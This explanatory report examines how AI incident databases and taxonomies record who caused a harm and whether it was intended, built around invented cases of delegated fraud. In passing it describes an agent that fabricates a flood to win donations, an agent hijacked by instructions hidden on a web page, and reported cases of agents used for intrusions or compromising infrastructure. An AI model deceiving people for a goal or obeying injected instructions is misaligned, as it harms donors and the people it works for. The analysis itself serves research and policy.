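# Classifying AI incidents by who caused them and whether harm was intended

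## What AI incident databases record

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused, or nearly caused, harm. Since the late 2010s, several organisations have kept public databases of these events so that engineers and governments can learn from them, much as aviation authorities keep records of crashes and near misses. Some label each case by who or what caused the harm and whether anyone intended it. These labels are easy to apply when a person uses AI as a simple tool or when a machine breaks down, but harder to apply when a person hands a job to an AI system and the system causes harm while doing it.

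An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or an email account, with little or no human input at each step. In an invented case, a fraudster tells an AI agent to collect money from strangers and gives no further instructions. The agent searches obituaries for recently widowed people, writes to them in the name of a charity that does not exist, answers their doubts and sends a payment link. Forty people pay, and the fraudster never reads any of the messages.

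The question of who caused a harm combines at least four others: who wanted it, who carried it out, who authorised it and who could have stopped it. When a fraudster uses an AI agent to get money from strangers, these questions have different answers. The fraudster wanted the harm, knowing that strangers do not hand over money for nothing. The agent carried it out by picking the victims and writing the lies. The fraudster authorised the job as a whole but no particular victim or lie, and the company that supplied the agent probably forbade fraud in its terms of use. The fraudster could have stopped it, and perhaps so could the supplier or the firm that processed the payments. An editor with only one field for "cause" has to record one of these answers and leave out the rest.

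In a variation of the fraudster's case, the person is a volunteer raising money for a real animal shelter, and the agent invents a flood because appeals about floods bring in more money. The agent does much the same thing as before, but the volunteer did not want it to. Both cases are delegated harm, which is harm that an AI agent carries out while doing work a person gave it, whether or not that person wanted the harm.

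### From news report to statistic

Many published figures on AI harm draw on the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its founder, Sean McGregor, began work on it in late 2018. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, describes the aim as a collective memory of failures, of the kind aviation and nuclear power already had. The Responsible AI Collaborative now runs the database.

Suppose a newspaper writes about the forty victims and someone submits the article. It enters the database as a report, meaning a source document with its own author, date and text. An editor then decides whether the report describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, harm or near harm, a real part played by AI, and any existing record of the same event. AI played a real part if the harm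 probably would not have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The charity fraud passes this test because the agent found the victims and wrote to them.

If no existing incident matches a report, the editor opens a new incident ID. The entry has a summary of about 500 characters, a date, and fields for who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. Later reports of the same incident, such as a second newspaper's story or a lawsuit a year later, go under the same ID. The editors record allegations without ruling on them, so an incident ID does not mean that anyone was found at fault. The database also includes near harm. If a bank clerk had talked every victim out of paying, the case would still belong in the database because someone outside the system prevented the loss. It usually would not belong if the agent's own safeguards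 had stopped the scheme.

Counting incidents by cause requires someone to classify them. The AIID hosts several taxonomies, which are sets of categories with rules for sorting cases into them. Some classify incidents by why they happened and others by what harm they did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of these taxonomies across the full database. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the basic fields were reliably filled in but the taxonomy fields were filled in inconsistently.

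Researchers at MIT have tried to fill that gap with the MIT AI Incident Tracker. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), large language models read the AIID's reports and label each incident under five taxonomies. One of these, the causal taxonomy, has labels for entity (human, AI or other), intent and timing. The tracker's website charts the totals by year and category.

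Other publications reuse these figures. The 2026 World Disasters Report used the tracker's output. The annual AI Index report takes its incident counts from the AIID. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) takes its counts from the AI Index and warns that the numbers for past years keep changing. The data in that chart therefore started in newspaper articles and passed through both the AIID and the AI Index.

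### The databases and their sizes

Krawczyk and colleagues, citing the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, say the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, or about four reports per incident. The database has grown quickly since. The batch that editors added between May and July ended at Incident 1618, and the database's *Large language model developers* page now includes Incident 1783. The highest incident number somewhat overstates how many incidents are live, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. The MIT tracker covers 1,600 AIID incidents, and its makers describe the patterns in it as indicative and in need of further analysis.

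The MIT AI Risk Repository, from the same group, is easy to confuse with the tracker, but it catalogues risks that researchers and institutions have described in published documents, so an entry may concern something that has never happened. The MIT group first used the causal taxonomy to sort these risks and later applied it to incidents. Globaia, an organisation that publishes its own list of AI failures, puts the repository at over 1,700 entries. Reports are also easy to mistake for incidents when comparing databases. Globaia credits the AIID with "over 5,000", which matches the number of reports and is several times the number of incidents.

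The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It listed about 19,533 entries at the start of December 2026, more than ten times the AIID's total. Much of the gap comes from how the two databases collect entries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and a vote across the articles about an event can change its first label. The OECD defines an incident as an event that involves actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to such harm.

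The hazard category is broad. Entries dated 1 December 2026 include a warning from Denmark's central bank about AI and financial stability and an announcement by Nvidia and SpaceX of a data centre in orbit, neither of which had hurt anyone. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD says later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a long-running story can be counted more than once.

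AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. It is now a public resource, independent of government and industry. Its scope is wider than the AIID's because it includes controversies and ordinary algorithms as well as AI. By 2022 it held more than 850 cases. Its definition of an incident, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, requires an event "that becomes public", which excludes harm that stays hidden.

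### Why people want separate counts

Identity checks, filters against criminal requests and ordinary policing might stop the fraudster, but they would not help with the volunteer, who asked for nothing wrong. The remedies for the volunteer's case are testing agents before release, limiting what they may do without approval, and monitoring them after release. A regulator with a limited budget would want to know which kind of case is becoming more common.

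Two proportions seem to show who caused AI incidents and whether harm was intended. The misuse share is the proportion of recorded incidents that coders attribute to people who meant to cause harm, and the autonomy share is the proportion they attribute to an AI system's own decisions or actions. Lawmakers already draw similar distinctions. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, lists loss of control of a model as a separate category. McGregor notes that H.R. 9333, a bill that reached the US Congress in June 2026, would separately define misuse, accidents, failures and several other terms.

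Researchers want to track trends in AI harms, and journalists want to report them. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) interviewed people in government safety institutes, industry, universities and civil society, who consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe. In Time, Booth (2026) used AIID figures to show that AI's potential for harm was becoming clearer, and McGregor recounts that the Guardian relied on the database's analysis to report deepfake fraud on an "industrial scale".

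In its summary, the MIT group reports that the proportion of incidents that are intentional and the proportion attributed to humans have both risen every year since 2021. But the charity fraud could count toward either the human or the AI share, depending on how the coder treats delegation, so these trends could mislead a quick reader into thinking that criminals are a growing problem and machines a shrinking one.

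Counting agent incidents as a group also doesn't show who intended the harm, because intent differs greatly between cases. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists a hacking campaign in which a Chinese state-linked group reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code to automate 80–90% of its intrusions. It also lists a case in which another Claude model reportedly compromised a real company's infrastructure during a cybersecurity test.

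### Reports and harms

All these incident counts depend mostly on the press and on voluntary submissions. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that the law requires airlines to report accidents, but makers of intelligent systems had no such duty, so the collection represents "public incidents" and not all known ones. Its first large batch came from links that two researchers had gathered, followed by Google searches in which an assistant opened relevant results from the first three pages. The European Union and the United States now require some reporting, but Mengesha and colleagues find these requirements narrow, with no obligation to publish what companies report.

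The same paper explains why a raw count is hard to read. It mixes how much people use AI, how often a given amount of use does harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. As a formula,

N = E × h × p

where N is the number of recorded incidents, E is exposure (the amount of use), h is the rate of harm per unit of use, and p is the chance that a harm ends up in the database. If use doubles and press interest doubles, N goes up fourfold while the technology is exactly as dangerous as before.

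The recorded share of each kind of incident is accurate only if the press is equally likely to report both kinds. Suppose there are 100 harms from misuse and 100 from agents acting in ways nobody wanted. If the press reports ten of the misuse cases and two of the others, misuse makes up 83% of recorded cases but only 50% of actual ones, even though every label is correct.

There is some reason to think that incident databases miss a larger share of autonomous behaviour than of misuse. Fraud has victims who go to the police and to reporters. When an agent deletes a company's files, the people who know about it may all work for the company, and McGregor argues that firms avoid written records of AI harm because plaintiffs could obtain them in court. Mengesha and colleagues add that news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow and diffuse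 harm. Nobody has measured the size of the gap between misuse and autonomous behaviour.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest working with trends, reasoning that a stable bias affects each period about equally and so largely cancels out. This is sound advice when the bias is stable, but in the AIID it changes with the editors' attention, as the editors point out. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incident IDs added from May to July 2026. After seeing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched local coverage and then worked backwards in time. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political influence incidents in that batch concern Kosovo. Nearly all of the 14 involve fabricated images or video of politicians and voters, which most coders would call misuse. One editor's search thus supplied almost a tenth of the quarter's new incidents. The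 roundup for February to April had drawn on similar searches of Balkan and other Southeastern European news.

Timing also affects the autonomy share. Atherton's May-to-July roundup groups 11 incidents under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and 27 under scams and impersonation. But several notable agent cases from late July reached the editors after the cutoff at Incident 1618, so Atherton held them for the next roundup.

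The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks changes in each theme's share of media coverage. Press-based data can show these changes directly, but estimating how often harm occurs requires separate evidence on how much people use the systems and how often harm goes unreported.

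## The MIT definitions of who caused a risk and whether it was intended

The MIT AI Incident Tracker labels incidents by entity, intent and timing. These labels were first used to sort published warnings about AI. They were based on an older scheme from *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), in which Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, set out to classify the circumstances that might lead to a dangerous AI system. Yampolskiy thought the least likely route was probably the one usually shown in films, where a machine becomes self-aware and rebels.

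Yampolskiy's grid classifies dangerous AI systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and how (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently), which gives eight pathways, lettered A to H. Purpose, mistake and environment count as external causes. A system that becomes dangerous independently, for instance by repeatedly improving itself, has an internal cause. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), a later paper that summarizes the scheme, describes AI made malevolent on purpose as the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against.

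Yampolskiy's grid classifies how a system became dangerous, so it fits the charity fraud awkwardly. Nothing had gone wrong with the fraudster's agent beforehand; it was an ordinary product doing a job for a customer. The MIT group read the grid more broadly, to include what people do with a working system. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, and places it under path B (on purpose, after deployment). The charity fraud would also go there if the coder looked only at the fraudster, but the grid has no pathway for a danger caused partly by the person and partly by the system.

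### Three rounds of revision

Slattery and colleagues chose Yampolskiy's scheme because it was simple, comprehensive, well defined and widely cited. They then used best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers code a sample of material with an existing scheme, revise the scheme where it doesn't fit, and repeat.

Before coding any risks, the MIT researchers split Yampolskiy's "how" into two variables, cause and intent. Cause could be internal, external, both or unclear. Intent could be intentional, unintentional, both, environmental or unclear, and the coder had to ask whether the risk arose from the intention of the AI system, an external actor or something else. The researchers translated Yampolskiy's "Independently" as internal and unintentional, so none of his eight pathways translated into harm that an AI system caused intentionally.

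Three coders tried this version and found "cause" too broad, because it seemed to include intent and timing. They replaced it with "actor", which could be AI, human, other or ambiguous. They also moved "environmental" from intent to actor, since coders had used it only to mean that nobody in particular had acted.

After a second trial, two coders reduced every variable to three levels. Most of the clearly described risks fell under one of two labels, such as human or AI, so the coders kept those two and put everything else under "Other".

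Four experts and potential users then reviewed the result. One objected that the term "actor" did not distinguish AI agents from AI tools, since people use guns to kill people but a gun is not an actor. The group changed the term to "entity". It also rewrote the definitions of intent, which two coders had found not specific enough.

The final definitions omit two parts of the early version that matter for delegated harm. The first is a "Both" level, whose example was an AI that people program to seek independence and that then starts to improve itself. A coder could have used that level for the charity fraud. The second is that the early question about intent named who might have had the intention.

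### The definitions and the coding rules

The final causal taxonomy has three axes with three labels each. The table gives the definitions from the version that Slattery and colleagues published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026.

| Axis | Label | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | "a decision or action made by humans" causes the risk |
| Entity | AI | "a decision or action made by an AI system" causes the risk |
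| Entity | Other | the risk comes from "human-AI interaction rather than either agent alone", or the cause is "ambiguous or unspecified" |
| Intent | Intentional | the risk is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| Intent | Unintentional | the risk is "an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" |
| Intent | Other | the source leaves it unclear whether the risk is intentional |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | the risk occurs "before the AI is deployed" |
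| Timing | Post-deployment | the risk occurs once someone has "trained and deployed" the model |
| Timing | Other | the risk spans both phases or has no clear time |

People often describe the scheme as a choice between human and AI, or between intended and unintended. But it has three levels on each axis, which makes 27 combinations, and coders have used "Other" for a fifth or more of the risks on every axis. (RiskNet, a later project, removed "Other".)

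The coder labels the entity that the source presents as the main cause. The coder follows the source's wording and does not infer what its authors meant. Each risk gets exactly one label per axis. If more than one label fits, the coder chooses "Other".

These rules conflict when a person and an AI system both contribute to a harm. A coder who looks for the main cause must choose one of the two, but a coder who decides that both labels apply must choose "Other". The rules do not state how large the smaller contribution must be before "Other" applies, so two careful coders could label the same account of the charity fraud differently without either making a mistake.

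The definition of "Other" has also changed. The published version covers interaction between humans and AI, which fits a delegated fraud fairly well. The website for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* still gives an older definition, "Due to some other reason or ambiguous". A coder using the website could reasonably think that "Other" is for unclear cases, and that a case where everyone's part is known belongs under Human or AI.

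### What the repository's proportions measure

The April 2025 version of the repository held 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Coders could classify 86% of the risks under the causal taxonomy. They attributed 41% of these to AI, 39% to humans and 20% to "Other", and labelled 34% intentional, 35% unintentional and 31% "Other". The version published in March 2026 has 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and its percentages hardly differ. It attributes 42% to AI, 38% to humans and 21% to "Other", and labels 35% intentional and 35% unintentional. In both versions, 62% of the risks occur after deployment.

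This table breaks down the post-deployment risks in the 1,612-risk version by who caused them and whether they were intended, as percentages of all the risks that coders classified.

| Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 18% | 5% | 3% |
| AI | 5% | 15% | 9% |
| Other | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The two largest cells match the two familiar kinds of AI harm, in which a person misuses a tool or a machine malfunctions. But AI also has 5% in the intentional column, about a fifth of all the intentional post-deployment risks. The intentional total therefore overstates the share of misuse, because it also includes AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

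The percentages are shares of the risk descriptions in the database. Fraud can enter the database ten times if ten documents warn about it, while a danger that nobody has written about is missing. Slattery and colleagues note that the database does not show how likely or severe any risk is. The 41% therefore does not mean that AI systems cause about two-fifths of AI harm.

The percentages also depend on how the sources phrase each risk. The MIT paper acknowledges that many writers who discuss bias probably hold developers responsible, but their sentences begin with words like "the model generates", so the coder has to choose AI as the cause.

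### Four versions of the charity fraud

The rules are easiest to test on a case whose facts are all known. Suppose every news report includes all the facts and is not biased towards any one cause.

In the simplest version, the fraudster dictates every step, from the choice of victims to the name of the fake charity. The fraudster makes the decisions and expects the result, so the labels are Human and Intentional.

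In the original version, the fraudster tells the agent only to get money from strangers, and the agent works out the rest. "Human" is still a good answer, because the fraud would not have happened without the order. "AI" is defensible, because the choice of victims and the lies were decisions "made by an AI system". The published definition of "Other" also fits, since neither party committed the fraud alone. Intent is less of a problem, because the strangers' loss was the expected result whether the goal was the fraudster's or the agent's.

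Intent is hard to code in the case of the volunteer at the animal shelter, who wanted an honest appeal and got an invented flood. Deceiving donors was an unexpected outcome of the volunteer's pursuit of that goal, which makes the case Unintentional. But the agent's goal was more donations, and it lied because lies about floods bring in money. Judged by that goal, the deception was expected and the case is Intentional. A coder who accepts both arguments has to choose "Other". The entity is equally unclear, because the agent made up the flood but the volunteer decided to let it send appeals that nobody had read.

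Suppose an outsider hijacks the volunteer's agent by hiding instructions on a web page. The agent reads the page while working and begins sending donations to the outsider's account. Human is the natural label because a person chose the harm. But Human could refer to the outsider, the volunteer or the company that supplied the agent, and the label does not show which one the coder meant. The case is Intentional if the coder meant the outsider, but Unintentional if the coder meant the volunteer.

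| Version | Entity | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster dictates every step | Human | Intentional |
| Fraudster asks only for money | Human, AI or Other | Intentional |
| Volunteer's agent invents a flood | Human, AI or Other | Intentional, Unintentional or Other |
| Outsider hijacks the volunteer's agent | Human or Other | Intentional, Unintentional or Other |

If a database held one case of each of the four versions, coders following the rules could classify between one and four of the cases as Human and Intentional, and between zero and two as AI.

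The definitions do not specify whose intent the coder should judge. Slattery and colleagues describe intent as a matter of "an entity pursuing a goal", without saying that it must be the entity chosen on the other axis. Adding that requirement would make the coding of the flood consistent, as either AI and Intentional or Human and Unintentional, but it would not fit their own examples. One of their examples of unintentional risk is an AI system that develops biases because of incomplete training data. A biased model has no expectations about its biases, so the expectation must be that of the people who built it. Yet the database also contains many risks labelled AI and Intentional, where the goal seems to be the system's, so the "Intentional" column mixes the goals of people with those of machines.

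The repair also fails when the entity is "Other", because there is then no single party whose expectations the coder could consult.

### The same choice in the domain taxonomy

The MIT group's domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, but several of its category names also include a cause.

Subdomain 4.3, on fraud, belongs to the domain "Malicious actors & misuse" and covers people who use AI to gain an advantage over others. The original charity fraud fits it well. The invented flood is also a deception for money, but it involves no malicious actor. Subdomain 7.1 covers AI that pursues its own goals, including systems that "act in conflict with ethical standards or human goals or values". The flood also fits this subdomain if winning donations by any means counts as the agent's own goal. Subdomain 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", is the only one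 whose definition mentions people delegating key decisions to AI. But its longer description is mostly about how delegating affects the people who do it, for example by weakening their critical thinking, and the donors who lost money to the volunteer's agent had not delegated anything.

Some risks span several domains, but the coder has to put each in the most relevant one. The flood counts as misuse if filed under 4.3 and as AI system safety if filed under 7.1. The hijacked agent could go under 4.3 or under 2.2, which covers attacks on AI systems.

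Each domain tends to have a typical pair of causal labels. In the 1,612-risk version, coders labelled 75% of the fraud risks (4.3) as Human and Intentional, and 49% of the risks about AI pursuing its own goals (7.1) as AI and Intentional. In the subdomain about delegation (5.2), they chose "Other" as the entity for 45% of risks, the highest share in any subdomain. That figure is based on only around 40 risks, but it suggests that when a source wrote about delegation, coders often couldn't settle on either a human or an AI as the cause.

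Subdomain 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", has the opposite pattern. Under its definition, harm from these capabilities may come from malicious people, misaligned systems (those whose goals conflict with human ones) or a plain failure, but coders gave 91% of its risks the entity label "AI". For these risks, the label mostly records which system has the capability and gives little information about who would use it. If a coder filed a large automated fraud under 7.2 because the AI agent was persuasive, the record could omit the fraudster.

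The placement of autonomous weapons shows how much the classification depends on the group's judgement. An early draft of the domain taxonomy listed them under AI capability and safety, but the final version puts them in 4.2, under malicious actors. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that such weapons can fail in ways nobody intended, but in most cases they attribute the risk to a purposeful decision by the people who control the weapon. That is a reasonable view of weapons, and the same reasoning would put the fraudster's agent under misuse, however much of the planning the agent did. The taxonomy does not make this a general rule for delegated tasks.

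The published paper numbers cyberattacks and weapons 4.2 and fraud 4.3, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative website reverses the two numbers. A "4.2" in a spreadsheet is therefore ambiguous unless the numbering used is specified. The misuse total is the same either way, because both categories belong to domain 4.

### Simple categories, and their use on events

Slattery and colleagues had good reasons to keep the scheme simple. They had to compare 74 documents that used the same words for different risks and different words for the same risk. Many existing taxonomies let one risk fall into several categories, which makes totals hard to interpret. The sources also tend to be brief, and for 136 risks they did not give enough information to assign even three labels. Separate fields for who wanted the harm, who authorised it and who could have stopped it would have been mostly empty.

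"The AI Risk Repository" also says the labels should be useful in policy. It suggests that regulators might address human decisions through training requirements and the actions of AI systems through technical standards. This is harder to accept, because it assumes that the label shows which remedy is needed. The volunteer's case could lead to either remedy, depending on a choice that the rules leave to the coder. The paper partly concedes this when it observes that many risks presented as being about AI require a person to do something differently.

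They also acknowledge that the scheme may trade some accuracy for clarity and simplicity, and that it assigns to one source many risks that arise from people and AI systems together. One person coded each risk and took some to the team for discussion. Nobody has formally tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way.

A separate objection is that the group built the scheme for risks described in documents, but the tracker now applies it to events. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether taxonomies of possible risks can be adapted to incidents, and how to resolve the mismatch between the two. In its guidance for AI assistants answering questions about its data, the MIT AI Risk Initiative itself asks them to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks.

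The mismatch is clearest in the rule that coders follow the source's wording. The rule suits a review of published warnings because the review aims to find out how authors describe risks, and a coder who corrected them would distort the data. But readers of an incident record want to know what happened. One newspaper might report that a scammer used AI to steal from widows, and another that an AI agent stole from widows. Under the rule, a coder would classify the first report as Human and the second as AI, even though the facts are the same. Incidents in the AI Incident Database have about four reports each, so a coder may find both wordings under one incident ID.

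"Other" also changes meaning. In the repository, it often means that an author's text was vague, and that text won't change. For an incident, it may mean that nobody yet knows what instructions the agent had, though a court case could reveal them a year later. It may also mean that all the facts are known and the person and the agent share the blame. A total for "Other" combines these cases, although more investigation would help only where the instructions are unknown.

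Under the MIT definition of timing, a product is deployed when end users, and not just developers, are using it. If an unreleased agent broke into a company's systems during its developer's own tests, the incident would be labeled Pre-deployment even though the victim was real.

The scheme is still usable for incidents. Unlike warnings, events involve particular people, instructions and logs that a coder can examine, often to find out who decided what. The definitions already refer to decisions, actions and goals. To cover delegated harm, they would also need to specify whose goal counts, which outcome that party must have expected, and how much the agent must decide for itself before the entity is no longer classified as Human.

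## How the AI Incident Database records people, systems and intent

Editors of the AIID, which supplies the incidents for the MIT scheme, fill in four lists for each incident: alleged developers, alleged deployers, harmed or nearly harmed parties, and implicated systems. Each list can hold several names, and the same name can go in more than one list. The records have no "cause" field, whereas the MIT scheme gives each incident one main cause. For the charity fraud, an editor would probably enter the company that supplied the agent as developer, "scammers" as deployer, the widowed people as harmed parties, and the agent and the payment service as systems.

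These lists keep information that a Human or AI label loses. For the hijacked fundraising agent, an AIID editor can name both the outsider and the volunteer. Incident 1680, on the AIID's *Claude Code* page, is a real case of this kind. An unknown attacker reportedly slipped instructions into an AI workflow at the software company Cline and obtained the credentials needed to publish an unauthorised version of its product. The AIID lists both "Threat actors" and Cline Bot Inc. as deployers, and also lists Cline Bot Inc. as a harmed party.

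The lists also let researchers study who is held accountable for a harm, which they could not do with human and AI labels alone. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 AIID incidents and 4,743 related reports, and found that identifying a responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended heavily on context, including who built the technology and who was harmed.

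The term "deployer" does not show whether delegated harm was intended. Atherton and McGregor define a deployer as whoever "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used" the system, which covers both the fraudster and the shelter volunteer. The two incident records could be almost identical, with the same developer and the same agent, and a reader would have to infer intent from whether the deployer was listed as "scammers" or "charity volunteers".

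The AI Incident Database has no required field for who chose the harmful goal or how closely anyone supervised the system. Its editors' guide distinguishes misuse, failure and security incidents, but these categories are aids to analysis and can overlap, so one incident can be all three. The guide also advises editors to leave their own interpretation of intent out of the description. This is sensible because the database records allegations, and a news report seldom proves a motive.

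Incident descriptions sometimes include details about supervision. For example, according to the summary of Incident 1669 on the AI Incident Database's *Agentic threat actors* page, an attacker ran an agent in an unattended mode inside the network of Thailand's Ministry of Finance. But counting unattended agents across the database this way would mean reading every summary, so researchers who want counts have to use the optional taxonomies.

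### Intent and autonomy in the two CSET taxonomies

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, contributed two taxonomies. Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, colleagues review their work, and CSET spot-checks a random selection before publication.

The older version has a field for the probable level of intent. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, an incident is "Deliberate or expected" if the system very likely did roughly what someone responsible for it would have expected. It is an "Accident" if the harm very likely came from the system behaving unexpectedly, and "Unclear" if the evidence is thin or contradictory.

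Unlike the MIT definition of intent, this definition specifies whose expectations count. Another CSETv0 field describes the responsible party as whoever had operational control of the system. The charity fraud is therefore deliberate, because the agent did what the fraudster expected, and the invented flood is an accident, because the volunteer expected honest appeals. The hijacked agent is still hard to classify, because the coder has to decide whether an outsider who seizes control of a system becomes responsible for it.

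The annotators labelled 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and four as deliberate or expected. Those four are a poor estimate of the share of incidents that involve misuse, because the field records whether the system's behaviour was deliberate or expected, not whether anyone intended the harm. If an employer's screening software rejected disabled applicants as its settings required, the incident could count as "Deliberate or expected" even though the employer never wanted to discriminate.

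CSETv0 records autonomy in a separate field. Autonomy is high when no human takes part in executing the action, medium when the system decides and a human oversees the resulting action, and low when the system only supports a human decision. The annotators rated autonomy as high in 31 incidents, medium in 36, low in 14 and unclear in 10. High autonomy was common among these incidents, which were mostly accidents. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian has high autonomy in this sense but no goal of its own, so these figures also differ from a share of autonomous incidents based on who or what made the harmful decision.

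The second version, CSETv1, replaced the intent field with a question, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page words as "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" The question covers deployment, but the definition beneath it refers only to whether someone designed the system to do harm. The fraudster deployed an ordinary commercial agent for a harmful purpose, so the answer is yes by the question's wording but no by the definition. For systems that were meant to do harm, the field also records whether the reported harm was the expected one.

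CSETv1's autonomy levels come closer to recording supervision. At level 1, the system operates without a human overseeing it at the time. At level 2, a human watches and can override it in real time, and at level 3, the system gives information to a human who decides whether to act on it. *CSETv1 Charts* says the level does not depend on whether the system's input came from a human or a machine. A person's order therefore does not make the agent less autonomous. Both fundraising agents are at level 1, but the separate question about intentional harm can distinguish them.

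Those two fields cover much of what a record of delegated harm needs, but not what the person authorised in advance. Parts of CSETv1 are also dated. One field records whether the AI was interacting with another AI, which the guidance says "happens very rarely". In July 2026, suspected China-linked hackers reportedly used a framework of several agents to break into Taiwanese government systems.

### Known and potential causes

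Annotators use the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) to record the task a system was meant to perform, the technology behind it and the likely technical cause of its failure. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists Nikiforos Pittaras as its maintainer and McGregor as a contributor.

News reports rarely explain how a system works, so annotators mark each label as "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential", meaning probable. They also attach the passage that supports each label and can add comments explaining their reasoning. The most common known failure, with 68 incidents, is generalization failure, roughly the inability to cope with conditions unlike those in training. Annotators marked the same failure as potential in another 24 labels. In all these fields, "goal" means a task such as face recognition or driving, not what the user hoped to gain.

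GMF fits misuse poorly because a criminal's tool may work without any technical failure. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this problem for malicious deepfakes and suggest that annotators need not apply GMF to them. That is reasonable for a study of technical failure, but GMF totals therefore cannot show what share of incidents involve misuse. The charity fraud might have no GMF labels, for example, while the invented flood could count as a failure.

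The known and potential labels would still suit delegated harm. An editor might know from the logs that an agent chose the victims, but only suspect that the user expected the agent to lie. Labeling the first as known and the second as potential would keep the suspicion from being counted as an established fact.

### The hosted MIT labels

The AIID also hosts MIT labels for entity, intent, timing and domain, which a language-model tool produces. Mylius developed the tool during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI and introduced it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025).

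In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covered 988 incidents. The entity was AI for 699 of them (71%), Human for 281 (28%) and Other for eight. The intent was Unintentional for 560 (57%), Intentional for 416 (42%) and Other for 12. The machine used "Other" far less than the people who coded risks for the MIT repository, who chose it for about a fifth of entities and almost a third of intents. This may be partly because the hosted definition of "Other" does not mention interaction between humans and AI. The incident reports may also have been clearer than the published warnings.

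Incidents labelled Intentional outnumber those labelled Human by 135. Even if every Human incident and all eight labelled "Other" were intentional, at least 127 incidents must be labelled both AI and Intentional. These could include cases where an AI agent carried out a criminal's plan or a system did what its makers intended.

The count of 699 incidents labelled AI is also a poor measure of how often systems pursue their own goals. Of the 261 incidents in the domain for AI system safety and failures, 253 involve a lack of capability or robustness. That leaves at most eight for AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities and the domain's other subjects combined. Most incidents labelled AI must therefore involve ordinary errors, bias, false information and other harms.

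These totals can change without any new events. The domain for malicious actors had 157 incidents in a March 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page and 283 in July 2026. Over the same period, the domain for AI system safety and failures fell from 270 to 261. A cumulative total can only fall if someone relabels or removes incidents, so some of the apparent growth in misuse could come from relabelling.

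### How much of the database each taxonomy covers

| Taxonomy | Who applies it | Incidents covered | Closest field to intent | Closest field to autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 | Two CSET annotators per incident | 100 | Whether the system behaved as expected | High, medium or low |
| CSETv1 | Two CSET annotators per incident | 214 (September 2024) | Whether someone developed or deployed the AI to do the harm | Levels 1 to 3 |
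| GMF | Annotators with technical expertise | 188 (September 2024) | None | None |
| MIT | A language model | 988 (July 2026) | Intentional, Unintentional or Other | None, though Entity is sometimes read this way |

The 2024 figures come from Paeth and colleagues. The database then had just over 750 incidents, of which CSETv1 covered a little over a quarter and GMF about a quarter. Incident numbers have since passed 1,840, so each taxonomy now covers little more than a tenth of the database unless annotators have added many classifications. In July 2026, the hosted MIT labels covered roughly three-fifths of the database's incidents, fewer than the 1,600 in MIT's own tracker.

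The human-coded taxonomies therefore have the most useful fields for delegated harm, but they have the least coverage of the period when agents became common. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* page no longer includes CSETv0 among the applied taxonomies, although CSETv0's own page is still online.

### New names for agents and their users

Editors have added agents to the vocabulary of the four basic lists. Atherton and McGregor reserve the system label "AI agent systems" for cases with evidence of consequential, multi-step action through tools or delegated authority. A product does not qualify just because its company calls it an agent or because it has access to tools. They also ask editors to describe the power the agent exercised, such as deleting files or sending messages.

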